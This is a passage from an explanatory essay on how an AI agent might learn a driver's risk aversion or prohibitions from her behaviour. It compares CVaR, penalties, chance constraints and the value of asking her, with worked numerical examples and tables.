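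Even a nearly perfect copy can have much worse outcomes in the tail. In *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019), Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues prove that if the agent's visits differ from the expert's by up to $\delta$, measured by the Wasserstein distance, the gap between their CVaRs can be at least $\delta/\alpha$. Suppose the driver never crosses the bridge but her copy crosses by mistake one morning in twenty. The copy's average loss from accidents is $0.05 \times 0.05 \times 100 = 0.25$ minutes per trip. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the CVaR of that loss is 5 minutes, 20 times as much.

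Lacotte and colleagues train the agent to match the expert's average cost and keep its CVaR no worse than the expert's. They don't know the expert's costs, so they use the cost function under which the agent does worst relative to the expert. In one test, where higher scores are better, the agent had to keep a pole balanced on a cart while random forces disturbed it.

| | Average score | Average of the worst 30% of runs |
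|---|---|---|
| Expert | 333 | 294 |
| Ordinary imitation | 296 | 109 |
| Risk-sensitive imitation | 319 | 208 |

Ordinary imitation came within about 11% of the expert's average score but earned little more than a third of the expert's score in the worst runs. Part of the shortfall in the worst runs came from unstable training. When Lacotte and colleagues averaged only the ten best of the last 100 policies, ordinary imitation scored 258 in the worst runs and their method scored 278.

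The experiments used 100 demonstrations, while the original work on the ordinary method used between 1 and 20. Learning about the tail takes more data because only the worst runs are informative. Those are 30 of the 100 runs at $\alpha = 0.3$, and would be only one at $\alpha = 0.01$. The method also takes $\alpha$ as given, so the agent can match an expert's tail without learning how risk-averse the expert is.

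### Many repetitions

The driver makes one trip each morning, but a company might install the same agent in a hundred cars. With a prohibition or a limit on each trip, the agent makes the same choice in every car, although the small risks it accepts on each trip can make an accident somewhere in the fleet likely. An agent with a penalty of 500 also makes the same choice in every car, because it counts 100 crossings as 100 times the 25 minutes it counts for one.

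A risk-averse agent may cross the bridge that the driver avoided every morning, depending on whether it applies CVaR to each trip or to the fleet's total cost. If it applies CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ to each trip, it takes the usual 10-minute detour. If it applies CVaR to the fleet's total cost, it sends the whole fleet across the bridge. With 100 independent crossings a day, the fleet averages 5 accidents a day and about 8.2 on the worst fifth of days, so a crossing counts as only 8.2 minutes per car, which is less than the detour.

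This follows from subadditivity, since independent risks partly cancel out when added together. The company may be satisfied with that, but each passenger still faces the 5% chance of an accident that the driver refused. If the agent is meant to treat passengers as the driver treated herself, it has to apply her risk attitude to each trip.

A limit on the whole fleet has the opposite effect, because a daily limit of 0.01 allows each of the 100 trips a risk of only about 0.0001, which might rule out most ordinary roads.

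### No safe option

Now suppose a flood closes the detour and the agent has to take someone to hospital. It can cross the bridge, where the probability of an accident is 0.05, or drive through a ford, where it is 0.1. Both routes take the same time, and an accident would be equally bad on either.

| Explanation | Bridge | Ford | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 25 | 50 | bridge |
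| Penalty of 500 | 25 | 50 | bridge |
| Chance constraint, $\delta = 0.01$ | not allowed | not allowed | none |
| Accidents forbidden | not allowed | not allowed | none |
| Bridge forbidden | not allowed | 10 | ford |

The agent with a prohibition on the bridge takes the ford, at twice the risk, because the ford isn't prohibited. The agents with a chance constraint or a ban on accidents have no permitted route, so their behaviour depends on what the engineers wrote for this case. In training, the multiplier may keep growing, as it did for the agent that must never touch the ground. An agent with a fallback could stop, as CoCoRL's does, which is reasonable before an intersection but dangerous on a railway crossing. It could instead choose the route that exceeds the limit by the least, which here is the bridge.

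The driver's ordinary trips don't show which fallback she would want, because she always had a route she considered acceptable. The engineers have to ask her or decide for themselves, preferably before a flood happens.

### The cost of each mistake

In the example of the usual bridge with a 40-minute detour, a driver who minimises CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ counts the crossing as 25 minutes. If the learner wrongly infers a prohibition, the agent takes the detour and, by her own valuation, wastes 15 minutes on every trip. If the driver instead has a prohibition and the learner wrongly infers risk aversion, the agent crosses and has about 5 accidents per 100 trips.

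Converting the accidents into minutes doesn't settle which mistake is worse. If each accident counts as 100 minutes, 5 accidents count as 500, while 100 crossings save 4,000 minutes of detours. The crossings seem worthwhile by that calculation, but a driver with a prohibition refuses to weigh accidents against minutes.

The mistakes also differ in how easily someone can correct them. If the agent takes a needless detour, the driver can complain and have it take the bridge the next day, but she may not be able to complain after an accident. However, if she never learns that the agent could have crossed, it may keep wasting her time for years.

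### Acting before the question is settled

The simplest policy is to choose only actions that are acceptable under every remaining explanation. If the learner is unsure whether the driver is risk-averse or has a prohibition, the agent takes the detour, a loss she would value at 15 minutes at most. However, under this policy an explanation with a probability of 1% can rule out an action just as easily as one with a probability of 60%, so someone has to decide when an explanation is too unlikely to count. There may also be no action that is acceptable under all of them, as in the flood.

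Alternatively, the agent can weigh the explanations by their probabilities. Let $q$ be the probability that the driver has a prohibition, and let $K$ be the net cost of breaking it, in minutes. If she is risk-averse instead, crossing gains 15 minutes. Crossing is then justified only if

$$(1-q) \times 15 > q \times K, \qquad \text{or} \qquad K < 15 \times \frac{1-q}{q}$$

| Probability of a prohibition | Crossing is justified if breaking it costs less than |
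|---|---|
| 1% | 1,485 minutes |
| 5% | 285 minutes |
| 20% | 60 minutes |
| 50% | 15 minutes |

With a 20% probability of a prohibition, the agent should therefore cross only if breaking it would be less bad than a 60-minute delay. Further evidence can change this threshold a lot. If the driver makes mistakes on 5% of mornings and the learner sees her cross once when the detour would take 40 minutes, the probability of a prohibition falls from 20% to 1.3%, and the threshold rises to 1,140 minutes. If she refuses to cross, the probability rises to 83% and the threshold falls to about 3 minutes.

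The agent can also ask her. A reliable answer would let it cross when she is risk-averse and take the detour when she has a prohibition, for an average gain of $0.8 \times 15 = 12$ minutes. If $K$ is 100, an agent that cannot ask takes the detour and gains nothing, so asking is worth 12 minutes on a single trip. If $K$ is 30, it crosses without asking, for an average gain of 6 minutes, so asking adds only 6 more. The answer is worth much more if it applies to every later trip, and within a week the gain may outweigh the time and annoyance of even a slow question.

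### Whether a prohibition can have a price

Someone with a real prohibition will object to $K$ itself. By definition, no reward justifies breaking a prohibition, so a finite $K$ turns it into a penalty, and the agent can then fail as in the shortest-path example. Suppose $K$ is 1,000 minutes and $q$ is still 20%. The agent stays off the bridge if the detour takes 40 minutes. If the detour takes 300 minutes, though, crossing gains 275 minutes if she is risk-averse. The average gain is then 220 minutes and the average loss is 200, so the agent crosses.

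One reply is that an infinite penalty would be unworkable, because any nonzero probability that an action is prohibited would outweigh any benefit. The learner can never be certain that a road the driver hasn't used is permitted, so the agent could never use a new road. People with strict rules don't act this way when they are unsure whether a rule applies. A strict vegetarian may still order soup in a restaurant, although the cook might have used meat stock.

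We can also separate the driver's rule from the agent's uncertainty about it. $K$ can then measure how bad the people responsible for the agent consider it to break a rule that she may or may not have, rather than how much she would have to gain before breaking her own rule. This makes the calculation coherent, but she may reasonably object that they have no right to choose $K$ for her.

A third reply replaces the penalty with a threshold. If the probability that the bridge is prohibited is above, say, 1%, the agent treats it as forbidden, whatever the reward and however long the detour. Otherwise it ignores the possibility. This is a chance constraint on breaking her rules. But the agent's behaviour changes abruptly at 1%, and an agent that ignores many separate possible prohibitions, each just below the threshold, will probably break a real rule eventually.

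When she is available, the agent can avoid the problem by asking her, and it then needs to know only what her time is worth. When she isn't, if the agent weighs the two explanations at all, its choice implies a judgment about how bad breaking the rule would be, even if it refuses to state one. With a 20% chance of a prohibition and a 40-minute detour, taking the detour treats breaking the rule as at least as bad as losing 60 minutes, and crossing treats it as no worse than that.
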